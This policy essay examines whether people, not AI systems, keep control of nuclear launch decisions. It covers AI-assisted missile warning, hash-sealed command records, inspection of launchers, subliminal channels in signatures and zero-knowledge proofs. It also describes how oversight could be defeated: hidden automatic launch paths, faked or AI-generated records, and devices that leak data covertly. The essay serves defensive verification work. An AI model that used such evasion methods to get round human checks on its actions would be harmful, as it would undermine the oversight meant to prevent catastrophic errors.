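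AI Frontiers warns that new boost-glide missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. It also notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later discarded them.

### Could AI make warnings better?

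The case for using AI in missile warning is strong. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that analysts may struggle to keep up with the growing amount of satellite and radar data. AI could compare a suspected launch's heat pattern with those of known missiles, or recognise unusual readings from a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. A system like this might have noticed the problem in 1983 before an alarm reached Petrov.

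Fewer false alarms would be a real benefit. If AI cut them from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, without missing more attacks, leaders would face a false alarm about every 27 years instead of every three. The chance that an alarm on an ordinary day signalled an attack would rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so most alarms would still be false.

An alarm on an ordinary day would be more likely real than false only if the system gave false alarms on fewer than about 1 day in 100,000. To be 95 per cent confident that it met this standard, engineers would have to watch it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. Simulations would be much faster, but they test only the problems their designers have thought of, which in 1983 might not have included sunlight on clouds.

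AI could also save time by analysing a warning in one minute instead of five. The President would benefit only if the government used the extra four minutes for checking. A military used to faster warnings might instead plan for faster launches. As Agahi points out, detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which can depend on political and military context that an AI system may lack. The missiles from the Kuril Islands were real, so even a system with no false detections would have shown them.

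AI is probably best used here to find reasons to doubt a warning of attack. It could watch for faulty sensors, list evidence that conflicts with the warning and compare the warning with past false alarms, while people still received the original by a separate route. An AI system that cast doubt on a real attack could still do great harm, so it should not be able to delete a warning or lower its priority.

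### When the decision is human in name only

A launch can still be a human decision when the leader relies on a machine's report, even if the report is wrong. Strong influence from the report does not by itself change this, since good evidence should influence a leader strongly.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system" without replacing human decisions outright. It is hard to say when this has gone so far that the person no longer contributes any judgement. A reasonable test is whether the leader could realistically have reached a different conclusion if the system was wrong.

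Exercises could measure this. Suppose staff show two leaders 100 correct warnings and 100 wrong ones, with the same supporting information they would have in a crisis:

| | Correct warnings accepted | Wrong warnings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Leader B | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

Leader A makes some mistakes but usually recognises a wrong warning. Leader B rejects correct and wrong warnings at almost the same rate, so B's refusals provide hardly any protection against the system's errors. Someone who saw only that B rejected 22 of the 200 warnings might mistake this for independent judgement. The fault may lie with the briefing rather than with B, because nobody can recognise a mistake without information that would reveal it.

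A President is unlikely to sit through 200 exercises, but the officers who prepare the briefings could. Their results would measure how well the warning system and its users worked together, but not whether a particular launch was a human decision. To determine that, investigators would have to find out whether anyone on the conference line had evidence that had not passed through the AI system, and whether there was time to raise a doubt. If the system had supplied all the evidence and nobody had time to question it, the President's choice would have been little more than the last step of an automatic launch.

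## Sealed records that show afterwards who gave the command

To establish how a leader came to order a launch, investigators would need records that the government could not have rewritten. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes a way to keep such records for armed drones and other remotely operated conventional weapons. Gubrud and Altmann note that the same drone can fire on a person's command or on its own, and that a software change may be enough to switch between the two. Inspectors could hardly prove that the software has no autonomous mode, and armed forces would not want them to read it. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggest checking individual attacks afterwards for evidence that a person ordered them.

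### The glass box

The state that owns the weapon would record what the operator saw on the console, the operator's hands on the controls (on video), the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record itself, while a separate device, the "glass box", would store only the time of the command to fire and a hash of the record. The hash would expose any later change to the record. The device is called a glass box because its design would be open for anyone to examine.

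A matching glass box on the weapon would detect the firing and record the time and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console would send its hash to the weapon's box, which would show that the two had been in contact.

An international organisation would inspect the boxes periodically and copy the hashes. Later it could ask the state for the record of a particular attack, recalculate the hash and compare it with the copy. Inspectors would choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record would no longer help an enemy. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record their remote attacks, and sees political will as the main obstacle.

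### What the order of the time stamps proves

If the console's box records a command at 14:30:05 and the weapon's box records the firing at 14:30:07, the command could have caused the firing. If the weapon fired at 14:30:03, the command could not have caused it, and the operator was perhaps approving an attack that the machine had already begun. The order of the time stamps can therefore rule out a human command as the cause, but it cannot prove that the command caused the firing. A weapon already programmed to fire at 14:30:07 would produce the first pair of time stamps even if the operator's command at 14:30:05 had no effect.

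The clocks must also agree. If each could be wrong by two seconds, the weapon might have fired before the command even if the timestamps show otherwise. A hash can establish the order without clocks if the weapon must receive the console's hash before firing and its box includes that hash in the firing record. Nobody can predict the hash of a record that does not yet exist, so the firing must have come after the command. Gubrud and Altmann's design sends the hash only after the attack, so it shows that the console and weapon were in contact but not whether the command came first.

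They also admit that it is difficult to prove a command "was the action of a particular person". They suggest that the operator and commander each guard a physical key, without which the weapon would not work. But a key, like the President's code card, can still be stolen or lent.

### Recording a nuclear order

Gubrud and Altmann thought their scheme was sufficient for nonstrategic targets but said that strategic issues might need stronger measures. No one seems to have published a proposal to apply it to nuclear launch orders, so the version below is original analysis. The closest published design, Forden's scheme for keys generated inside the warhead, would also help inspectors count warheads, but it would not record decisions.

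A nuclear version would need at least five records:

| Record | Contents | What investigators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | The briefing as the leader saw and heard it, the sensor readings behind it, and the version and output of any AI system that summarised them | Whether a summary left something out |
| Order displayed | The text on the signing device's screen and the hash of the full strike plan | Whether the leader saw the order they signed |
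| Approval | The signature, the time, the result of each identity check and the aide's statement | Who was present and what they did |
| Message sent | The emergency action message, its routes and any cancellation | Whether it matched the approval, and when it left |
| Crew's check | Everything the crew received, the result of each check and the time of each key turn | Whether the crew had a valid order, and what never reached them |

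Separate devices should seal these records, because comparing them could show where something went wrong. In the earlier example of a cancelled launch, headquarters' record would contain both the order and the cancellation signed at 14:12, but the crew's would contain only the order. Investigators could then clear the crew and examine the router that connects it to headquarters. The router's log might show that it had wrongly classified the link as compromised.

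Each entry in the record should include the hash of the previous one, so that anyone who changed an old entry would break its link to the next. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, use this method to track warheads through storage, transport and repair.

A missile destroys any recorder it carries. Altmann proposes that conventional weapons with this problem send their data to the control station before the attack, and a missile could similarly send its data to its launch site or submarine. A submarine on patrol would have to keep its hashes aboard until it returned to port, since transmitting them might reveal its position. Until then, investigators would rely on the recorder's resistance to tampering. The recorder should also be unable to hold up an order, because a fault could otherwise prevent a launch. A missile therefore should not have to wait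 for a hash before it fires.

Investigators would need a standard to judge the records against. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states have not clearly defined which nuclear actions must remain under human oversight. A complete record might show that an AI system wrote the briefing and chose the route, and people could still disagree about whether a human was in control. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". That standard would be too strict here, because no leader could judge a missile warning without processed satellite and radar data.

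### Guessing an order from its hash

Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who broke into the collection of hashes would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true for a long video, because the video contains too much random detail for anyone to guess. A launch order is much shorter. If only 1,000 orders are possible, anyone who obtains the plain hash of one can hash all 1,000 and see which matches. At a million guesses a second, this takes a thousandth of a second. Including the time of the order in the hashed text hardly helps, because a day has only 86,400 seconds, and trying every order with every second would take less than a minute and a half.

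The remedy is to add a secret random number before hashing:

seal = hash(order, random number)

If the random number has 128 bits, a machine making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try every number with a single order. To open the seal, the state reveals the order and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. *SOBA* (2011), a paper on auditing elections, uses the same method to keep ballot identifiers "secret but indelible".

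The state cannot use the random number to change its account of the order later, because it would have to find a different order and number with the same hash. It could claim to have lost the number, though, so the rules should treat a lost number as a failure to produce the record.

Investigators may need to see one item without seeing the rest. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, show how to arrange this in a proposal for North Korea to declare its nuclear sites gradually. With eight items, the method works as follows:

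1. The state seals each item with its own random number, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, and gives only the last hash to the other side.
4. To open one item, it reveals that item, its random number and three other hashes: the item's neighbour, the neighbouring pair and the other group of four.
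5. The other side recalculates the last hash and checks that it matches, without learning what the other seven items contain.

A seal may have to last for decades, and hash functions can fail. Philippe and colleagues point out that researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, though experts had expected this for years. They recommend combining several functions and sealing records again if doubts arise about those in use. Perry and Zhukov place an American and a Russian hash side by side, so a forger would have to defeat both. Using two hashes doesn't protect secrecy in the same way, because someone who could work backwards from either one could read the record.

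### Entries on a fixed schedule

Even if nobody can read an entry, its arrival may reveal that something has happened. If a rival received a new hash only when the President was considering a launch, a hash that arrived at 3 a.m. during a crisis might persuade the rival to strike first. The box should therefore make an entry every ten minutes, whether or not anything has happened. Most entries would contain only the words "no order" and a new random number. Without a new number each time, all the "no order" entries would have the same hash, and any other entry would stand out.

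This would produce 52,560 entries a year, taking up less than two megabytes at 32 bytes each. Philippe and colleagues apply the same idea to places instead of times. In their proposal, North Korea would seal an entry for each of about 151,000 points on a map, and most entries would record that nothing was there. North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, but nobody could tell how many from the number of entries.

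Perry and Zhukov's system adds an entry whenever something happens to a warhead. They acknowledge that an observer could use satellite images to guess which entries belong together. A state could probably accept this risk for repairs, but not for launch orders.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses the civilian problem of how to hold courts and police to account for secret surveillance orders. The researchers found that cryptographic methods could work at the scale of the American federal courts, and they present their design as a general framework for secret processes. An extra entry would attract little attention in a court system that issues many orders, but a nuclear command may go decades without a real entry, so it needs the empty entries much more.

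Fixed schedules have two drawbacks. An official could have almost ten minutes to alter a record before the box sealed it, although shorter intervals would help. A power cut that stopped the entries during a crisis might also alarm a rival. Leaving the hashes in the box until a routine inspection would avoid that alarm, but the owner would have access to them for longer and an attack might destroy them. It might be better to send them to a neutral custodian who kept quiet about gaps, if the two sides could agree on one.

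### When the sealed record is false

A hash can show that a record has not changed since someone sealed it, but not that the record was true at the time. If officials seal a video of an actor playing the President, or one that an AI system generated, the hash will match whenever anyone checks it. Faking such a video was much harder when Gubrud and Altmann proposed their scheme in 2013.

Philippe and colleagues include a random number from the inspectors in each sealed entry, which proves that the state sealed the entry after receiving the number. Suppose a screen in the President's room displays a number that the inspectors issued at 14:00, and the box seals the video at 14:10. The state must have finished the video in those ten minutes, but that is probably enough time for software to insert the number into a scene that officials filmed the week before.

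A camera that signed its footage would make it harder to substitute another file, but someone could point the camera at a screen showing a fake. Separate records from several people offer better protection. To fake an approval, officials would need matching records from the President's device, the aide, the command centre and the crew, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. Even separate records would not expose a government that let a machine decide and then had people carry out each step, because every record would be genuine.

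Perry and Zhukov accept that any verification system depends on accurate data. They argue that the United States and Russia have good reasons to keep accurate warhead inventories, because errors could make them lose track of a weapon and satellites might expose a fake second database. This argument applies to only part of a launch record. Crews need correct messages and codes, so a state that falsified those could disrupt its own forces. A launch does not require a video of the President, so a state could fake one without causing any disruption. Investigators should therefore give more weight to records that the forces rely on than to records made only for inspectors.

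### Signs that a weapon acted alone

Investigators need the cooperation of the state that made the sealed records to use them. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for physical evidence that a drone acted without human control, which investigators can sometimes do without its owner's help. Such evidence could include reactions faster than a person's, swarms too large for people to coordinate, and wreckage with no means of receiving remote commands. The war in Ukraine has left plenty of wreckage, since each side has fielded more than a million drones.

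These signs would be less informative after a nuclear launch:

- Reaction speed: a launch seconds after a warning would suggest an automatic trigger. But engineers could add a delay of several minutes to make an automatic launch look human.
- Scale: one person can order the launch of hundreds of missiles by choosing a prepared plan. Kallenborn notes a similar difficulty with drones that follow pre-programmed routes.
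- Recovered hardware: little would remain of a warhead that had exploded. The best evidence about the decision would be in command posts, which the owner controls and an enemy may have destroyed.

Intercepted orders, which Kallenborn also mentions, would probably be more useful, but they can be hard to interpret, as American intelligence found with the Soviet missile test of 1984. Physical evidence may be most useful for deciding which records to open. Altmann suggests inspectors might ask for the record of an attack if a weapon had reacted suspiciously fast.

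### Inspecting the equipment in advance

Inspectors could also look in advance for ways an AI system might give a command. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes dividing a weapon's systems into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. Inspectors would assume that AI controls everything in the secret zones and trace which commands could come from them. If a drone's firing mechanism accepts commands only from a human operator, through a short program that inspectors can read, AI elsewhere in the drone cannot fire the weapon.

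A nuclear state could open the leader's signing device and the launch equipment to inspection while keeping its intelligence and planning software secret. Inspectors could confirm that the launch equipment accepts only signed orders and that the device signs only when someone presses a button. This would be good evidence that a launch requires a person to act, but it would not show how much the secret software had influenced that person.

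Engineers could change the code as soon as the inspectors left, so Mittelsteadt would have inspectors keep a hash of the code and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. A device could also make this comparison continuously, but the owner might defeat it by keeping a clean copy for the device to hash while running a different program.

Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that would recognise a computer's normal radio emissions and raise an alarm if they changed. Researchers testing a similar idea detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Nuclear states would probably refuse to have such a sensor in a command post, because the emissions can reveal what a computer is processing.

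Mittelsteadt's suggestion that inspectors look for AI chips is out of date. It relied partly on a forecast that specialised chips would soon make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems. Inspectors could now conclude little from finding AI circuits in a command post, because many ordinary phones and laptops contain them, or from finding none, because general-purpose processors can also run AI models, as Mittelsteadt acknowledged.

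### What proof is worth after nuclear use

Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary whom Mittelsteadt quotes, thought verification should detect a serious violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. A sealed record of a nuclear launch could not meet that standard. Altmann's inspectors would open it months later, but a country under attack would have only minutes to respond. The boxes and the people who could explain the records might not survive.

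Suppose one missile flies because a router withheld a cancellation. The state that launched it could immediately open its records to show that the President had cancelled the order. The target country would have half an hour or less to obtain the records, check their hashes and satisfy itself that nobody had staged them, and it would probably suspect a trick.

The records would be more useful after a limited nuclear strike that both governments survived. Courts could use them to decide whether a leader, an officer or an engineer was responsible. Engineers might need them more urgently, because faulty software that contributed to one launch could still be handling messages for the rest of the force. Leaders might also take more care if they knew investigators would see the records, though advisers who feared a trial might speak less frankly.

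### Auditing exercises, false alarms and cancelled orders

Exercises would give auditors far more to examine, and the United States already measures part of the chain. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. Under this instruction, each missile flight test begins, where feasible, with an exercise emergency action message. The armed services measure how reliably crews receive, decode and authenticate the message and operate the PAL, and report the results each year.

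These measurements start after the decision, so they don't cover what a leader saw or understood. They estimate how reliably crews "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed", and a crew that stopped to question a valid order would presumably lower the score. An audit of human control would also need exercises in which crews should not launch, because the order has an invalid code, the order has been cancelled or the warning is false. STRATCOM also grades an airborne command post's radio link, giving the top grade to one that works 99 per cent of the time, but this grade would not reveal whether a router was losing cancellation messages.

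The military could seal the record of every exercise and let auditors choose afterwards which to open. Staff could not then prepare only the exercises they expected auditors to examine. Suppose the military holds 200 exercises in a year, and staff alter the records of ten after sealing them. Auditors who open 20 at random have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one altered record, and opening 50 raises this to about 95 per cent. Forden uses the same arithmetic for counting warheads. If inspectors check 50 out of 1,550 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 89 are missing.

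As with false alarms, auditors would need a long run of exercises to show that failures are rare, about 3,000 without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that crews wrongly launch after fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancelled orders. The Air Force simulates Minuteman launches only twice a year, so most of the exercises would have to be simpler ones that test the messages but not the missiles.

Hayes also doubts that peacetime tests can predict how the system would perform in a nuclear war, when equipment would fail and procedures would change abruptly. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who thought a single figure for the reliability of wartime communications would be meaningless. Exercises are therefore better for finding faults than for estimating how often a launch would go wrong.

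False alarms are better evidence of how people use their judgement, because those involved do not know that the attack is not real. After the false warning of November 1979, sealed records could have shown what was on NORAD's screens, when officers contacted the sensor stations and what they learned. If an AI system had summarised the warning, auditors could have compared its summary with the sensor readings and checked whether anyone had doubted it. Unlike most investigators of a nuclear strike, they would have had living witnesses and intact equipment, and they would have known that the warning was false.

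A real order that a leader cancelled in time would be even more informative, because it would test the whole chain, including whether the cancellation reached the crew. A government might prefer to hide such an event, or an embarrassing false alarm, but a fixed schedule for making entries would make that harder. If a witness reported an alarm at 3 a.m. one night, auditors could ask for the entries from that hour, and the government could not claim that it had never made any.

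## What one nuclear state could prove to another

A rival state wants to know in peacetime that no missile can be launched unless a person decides to launch it, because an audit after a launch would come too late. It has to learn this from a government it does not trust. The claim is also unusually broad, because it covers every way that government could launch a missile, including ways it has never disclosed.

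### A second path to launch

Suppose Country A invites experts from Country B to watch an exercise in which nothing is faked. A's leader reads an order on a trusted display and signs it, officers check the signature, and a crew turns its keys to launch a test missile. B now has good evidence that A can launch by human decision, but no evidence about whether A can also launch without one.

Further demonstrations would not help. Suppose B thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that A has a secret automatic path. If A has one, A will keep it switched off while the visitors are there, so the exercise will go as well as it would without one. After 100 flawless exercises, B should still put the chance at 1 in 5.

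One genuine signed order likewise shows only that this order followed the rule. An order sent by another path might need no signature. Even the path that B saw could run without a person on another day, because a program holding the leader's key would produce equally valid signatures.

Some nuclear states have had a second path for authorising a launch. Perimeter, the Soviet backup system, could reportedly bypass the normal chain of command and pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer, according to War on the Rocks. Soviet leaders in the 1980s could have honestly demonstrated their normal chain without revealing Perimeter. Eisenhower's secret instructions also gave American commanders a second path. If Admiral Felt did pass that authority further down without approval, Eisenhower could have sincerely given an inaccurate description of the American system.

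A rival needs to know only that every path a launch order can take, including the backups, depends on a person who could refuse. Demanding that a state have only one path would be unreasonable, because a state with no backup could lose its ability to retaliate if an enemy killed its leader.

### Can anyone verify the pledges?

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Lin (2025) argues that past treaties limited things that satellites could see, such as submarines, silos and missile tests, whereas AI development happens indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. Even on-site inspectors could not tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose.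 Lin advises states to manage the risks of their own systems through self-restraint.

In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a policy brief from the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Saltini (2025) writes that even if every nuclear-weapon state declared that humans would have the final say, there would be "no simple way to verify this". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons.

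Some precedents support the pessimists. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had done so, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it.

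Other treaties worked reasonably well without proving everything. The START treaty of 1991 barred both sides from encrypting most of the data that missiles transmit during flight tests, so each could monitor the other's. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. These measures did not rule out secret missiles, but building enough of them to be militarily useful would have required factories, crews and test flights that the other side had a fair chance of noticing.

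A secret launch path is much easier to hide, since it might need only a radio receiver and a short program. But Lin's argument concerns limits on AI, and a promise that a person must act before any launch is narrower. Inspectors could check the launchers instead of finding every AI system in the country, because every launch path has to end at a weapon. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers, China has about 550, and Britain and France have about 96 between them, according to Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Inspectors could ask what signals each launcher accepts and whether any signal can start a launch without a key turn. In the Soviet test of 1984, the second missile must have had equipment to accept an order from the first.

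Sampling works less well for finding altered launchers than for counting warheads. Suppose a state has 400 launchers and inspectors examine 40 at random. If the state has secretly altered 20 to fire automatically, the inspectors have about an 88 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. If it has altered one, the chance is 10 per cent. A few uncounted warheads hardly affect a treaty limit, but one automatic launcher could start a war. Inspectors would also struggle to reach submarines on patrol, and the state could alter a launcher after they left.

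Even so, B learns more from an inspection that could find an automatic path than from a demonstration that is certain to succeed. Suppose B again starts with a 1 in 5 suspicion that such a path exists, and each visit has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it if it does. If ten independent visits find nothing, B's estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. But if B also thinks that a quarter of the possible secret paths would run only through sites that inspectors may never enter, no number of visits can bring the estimate below about 6 per cent.

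Lin is probably right that no inspector could certify a command system as free of AI, but a rival might still learn something about human control. How much it could learn depends mostly on how close inspectors can get to the launchers, and nuclear states have strong reasons to keep them away.

### Sensors on an opponent's territory

A similar conflict arose over sensors for detecting secret nuclear tests. From the late 1960s, Gustavus Simmons and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories worked on authenticating the sensors' data. The sensors would sit in boreholes in the country under observation, called the host, and send seismic readings to the other side, called the monitor. The monitor feared that the host would replace the recording of an explosion with one from a quiet period, and the host feared that the equipment would transmit something besides seismic readings.

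The host needed to be able to read whatever left its territory, which ruled out encrypting everything. The monitor needed to know that the readings had not been forged, so plain readings alone were not enough. One answer was to send the readings in plain form with a short tag that the sensor calculated using a secret key. The host could read the data but not forge the tag. The monitor would later change the key and give the host the old one, so that the host could confirm that the old tags had contained no hidden information.

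Once both sides had the old key, though, either could have forged an old reading, so neither could prove its case to a third country. Digital signatures solved this problem, and they would also solve it for investigators examining a launch order.

A state could attach a similar device to its launch equipment. Every hour, the device might sign a message such as "no launch command accepted", which the host could read before sending. But it would monitor only the switch to which engineers had attached it. Sensors could help the monitor find undeclared test sites because an explosion shakes the ground, sometimes detectably hundreds of miles away. An undeclared launch path would produce no comparable signal.

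### Messages hidden in a signature

Simmons found another difficulty in 1978. The United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Equipment in the silos would sign its reports, and the United States would be able to read the reports but not forge them. Simmons realised that the signatures could also carry secret messages, through what is now called a subliminal channel.

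Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one report can have a vast number of valid signatures. A device rigged to leak information can try random numbers until the last ten binary digits of the signature match a secret message. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which a fast chip could make in a second or less. The signature is still valid and looks random to anyone who does not know the trick. Ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

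A device on launch equipment could leak sensitive information, such as a change in the alert level, by choosing among several valid signatures for the same report. Designers can prevent this by using a method that allows only one valid signature for each report. The host would check each signature before releasing it. It would also send reports on a fixed schedule, because a device could otherwise signal by sending some of them late.

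The two sides would still have to agree on who builds the device. The host could make ten copies and let the monitor choose one to install and nine to take apart. If the host had rigged one copy, the monitor would have only a 1 in 10 chance of installing it, and otherwise a good chance of finding the fault.

### Proving a statement without revealing why

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Arms control researchers became interested in these proofs because inspectors want to know whether an object is a genuine warhead, but a warhead's design is among the inspected country's most valuable secrets.

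In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version. The host fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors, which count how many get through at each point. A plain measurement would reveal something about the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a count beforehand. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through at one point, the host loads 700, and the total is 1,000. If it would let 450 through at another, the host loads 550. For a genuine warhead, the inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about its shape. A fake that let 400 neutrons through at the first point would give a total of 1,100.

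The host might try to cheat by loading 600 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors and places a trusted warhead beside the object under test. The inspectors then randomly assign one set to each object. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, that set has an even chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead and giving a total of 900. A cheating host would pass ten rounds only about 1 time in 1,000. Researchers at Princeton later tested the principle on arrangements of metal cubes.

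The inspectors still need a good reason to trust the reference warhead. They might choose it themselves from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on.

The 2025 proposal by Perry and Zhukov for tracking warheads applies the idea to records. Each side would seal its data about every warhead and then give a short mathematical proof that the sealed data obey the treaty's limits. A simpler calculation shows how anyone can check a total without seeing the numbers that make it up. Suppose a state has 3, 5 and 2 warheads at three bases. It picks a random number for each base and calculates:

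seal = 2<sup>warheads</sup> × 3<sup>random number</sup> (mod 23)

| Base | Warheads (secret) | Random number (secret) | Seal (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| East | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| South | 2 | 6 | 18 |

Multiplying the seals adds up the numbers inside them. The product of 4, 12 and 18 is 864, which leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 23. The state reveals only that it has 10 warheads in total and that its random numbers add up to 12. The other side calculates 2<sup>10</sup> × 3<sup>12</sup> (mod 23), gets 13 as well, and accepts the total.

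North's seal does not reveal how many warheads are there, because five warheads with the random number 1 would also give 4, as would any other count from 0 to 10 with a suitable random number. In this small example, North could also lie by later claiming that the seal had contained a 5. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows how to find a second match, although a powerful quantum computer could find one in this type of scheme.

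With this calculation, the state could also hide five extra warheads at one base by sealing a count of −5 at another, so it needs to prove that no count is negative. The calculation also reveals the state's total, whereas a full zero-knowledge proof could show that the total was within the limit without revealing it.

### What such a proof could cover

A state could apply these methods to the sealed records of its launch orders. It could prove to a rival that each entry contained either "no order" or an order with valid signatures from at least two keys on an approved list. The rival would not learn which entries contained exercise orders, what those orders said or who signed them.

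| Statement | What a zero-knowledge proof could show |
|---|---|
| Every order in the record met the signing rule | All of it |
| Two different people used the keys | Nothing, because one person or a program might have had both |
| The signers understood the order and could have refused | Nothing, because neither fact is in the signature |
| The record contains every order | Nothing by itself. Inspectors would have to establish that launchers reject any order missing from the record |
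| No launcher accepts orders by another route | Nothing, because a hidden route leaves no entry |

The proof depends on the list of approved keys, just as the neutron test depends on the reference warhead. Observers could watch officials receive their signing devices, which would give some evidence that people held the keys on that day. If an official later connected a device to an AI agent, the yearly proof would look the same.

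A zero-knowledge proof would mainly help to protect secrets during a wider inspection. If inspectors had already confirmed that certain launchers accept only recorded orders, the proof could show that those orders met the rule on human authorisation without revealing the state's war plans. Without the inspection, the proof would cover only the records that the state chose to keep, and the rival could not rule out unrecorded orders.

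### Why a state might refuse

Inspectors who learn how a command system works also learn how to disrupt it. To show that a launcher has no hidden receiver, a state would have to reveal the receivers the launcher has, and an enemy could try to jam them. If the state listed the rooms where officials sign orders, an enemy could use the list to target them.

Even the signing rule could help an enemy plan a strike on the leadership. If any two of five officials can authorise retaliation, an enemy must kill or isolate four of them to prevent it. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the names and the number of officials, and show only that at least two had signed. But the enemy would still learn that a single surviving official could not authorise retaliation.

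A state may also benefit from a rival's uncertainty. Senior Russian officials have said that Perimeter still works, according to War on the Rocks, but outsiders disagree about how much of it is automatic. An attacker who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing Russia's leaders has to consider that a machine might retaliate. If Russia proved that a junior officer had to agree, the attacker might hope that the officer would refuse. Such proof would weaken deterrence less for a state with submarines at sea, because an attacker already has to expect that some crews would survive and fire.

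These objections apply most strongly to disclosing wiring, locations and procedures. They are weaker against a general statement of which tasks a state does not let AI do, because that reveals little about where to aim a missile.

### Why it might agree

Saltini warns that when one state adopts AI in its nuclear forces, others may feel compelled to match it or change their doctrines. If Russia thought that American software could order a strike within seconds, it would have a reason to automate its own response, and Russian false alarms would then become more dangerous to the United States. Each government can therefore make itself safer by convincing the other that a person still has to authorise its launches.

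A state could also use evidence from peacetime to answer a false accusation. Suppose someone publishes a forged memo in which Country A's defence minister gives an AI system authority to launch. A's denial would prove little, because A would deny a genuine memo too. If A had already let inspectors confirm that its launchers need a person to turn a key, the forgery would be less convincing, and A could invite them back to check that nothing had changed. This works only if A is willing to let inspectors in during a crisis, because a refusal after years of inspections would look like an admission of guilt.

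The promise would also have a domestic benefit. Before a government could promise that every path a launch order could take includes a person, its engineers would have to find all the paths, and they might discover one that its leaders did not know about.

### Proposals under discussion

Some advocates want governments to begin with shared definitions. A definition is not proof, but a rival needs one to know what would break a promise of human control. The Arms Control Association records that Pakistan has said it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia, however, opposes putting that phrase into international agreements. Lin likes such phrases even without firm definitions, because they direct attention to what the human actually does. In Lin's example, a leader would still count as "in the loop" if an AI system ran everything from the sensors to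 a confident recommendation and the leader knew nothing else. Governments could avoid some of the argument over words by listing physical acts, such as a person reading the order before signing it.

Declarations of where a state will not use AI would be more informative. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants states to keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and not to use AI to select nuclear targets. The United States could hardly declare its whole nuclear command free of AI, since Kimball quotes the head of STRATCOM as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". A narrower declaration might say that no AI system can create, sign, alter or withhold a launch order or its cancellation. Nobody could fully verify it, but one defector or leaked document could show it to be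 false, whereas a vague promise to keep humans in control could not be disproved this way.

Technical talks would cost little and need no inspections. Kimball called for them again in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), and suggested that Presidents Trump and Xi begin talks on nuclear risks and AI at their September summit in Washington. The United States has shared safety ideas with an enemy before. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, publicly described the new American coded locks, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Engineers could likewise discuss how to stop a router from losing cancellations without revealing the layout of their own networks, though the talks would not prove that anyone had followed the advice.

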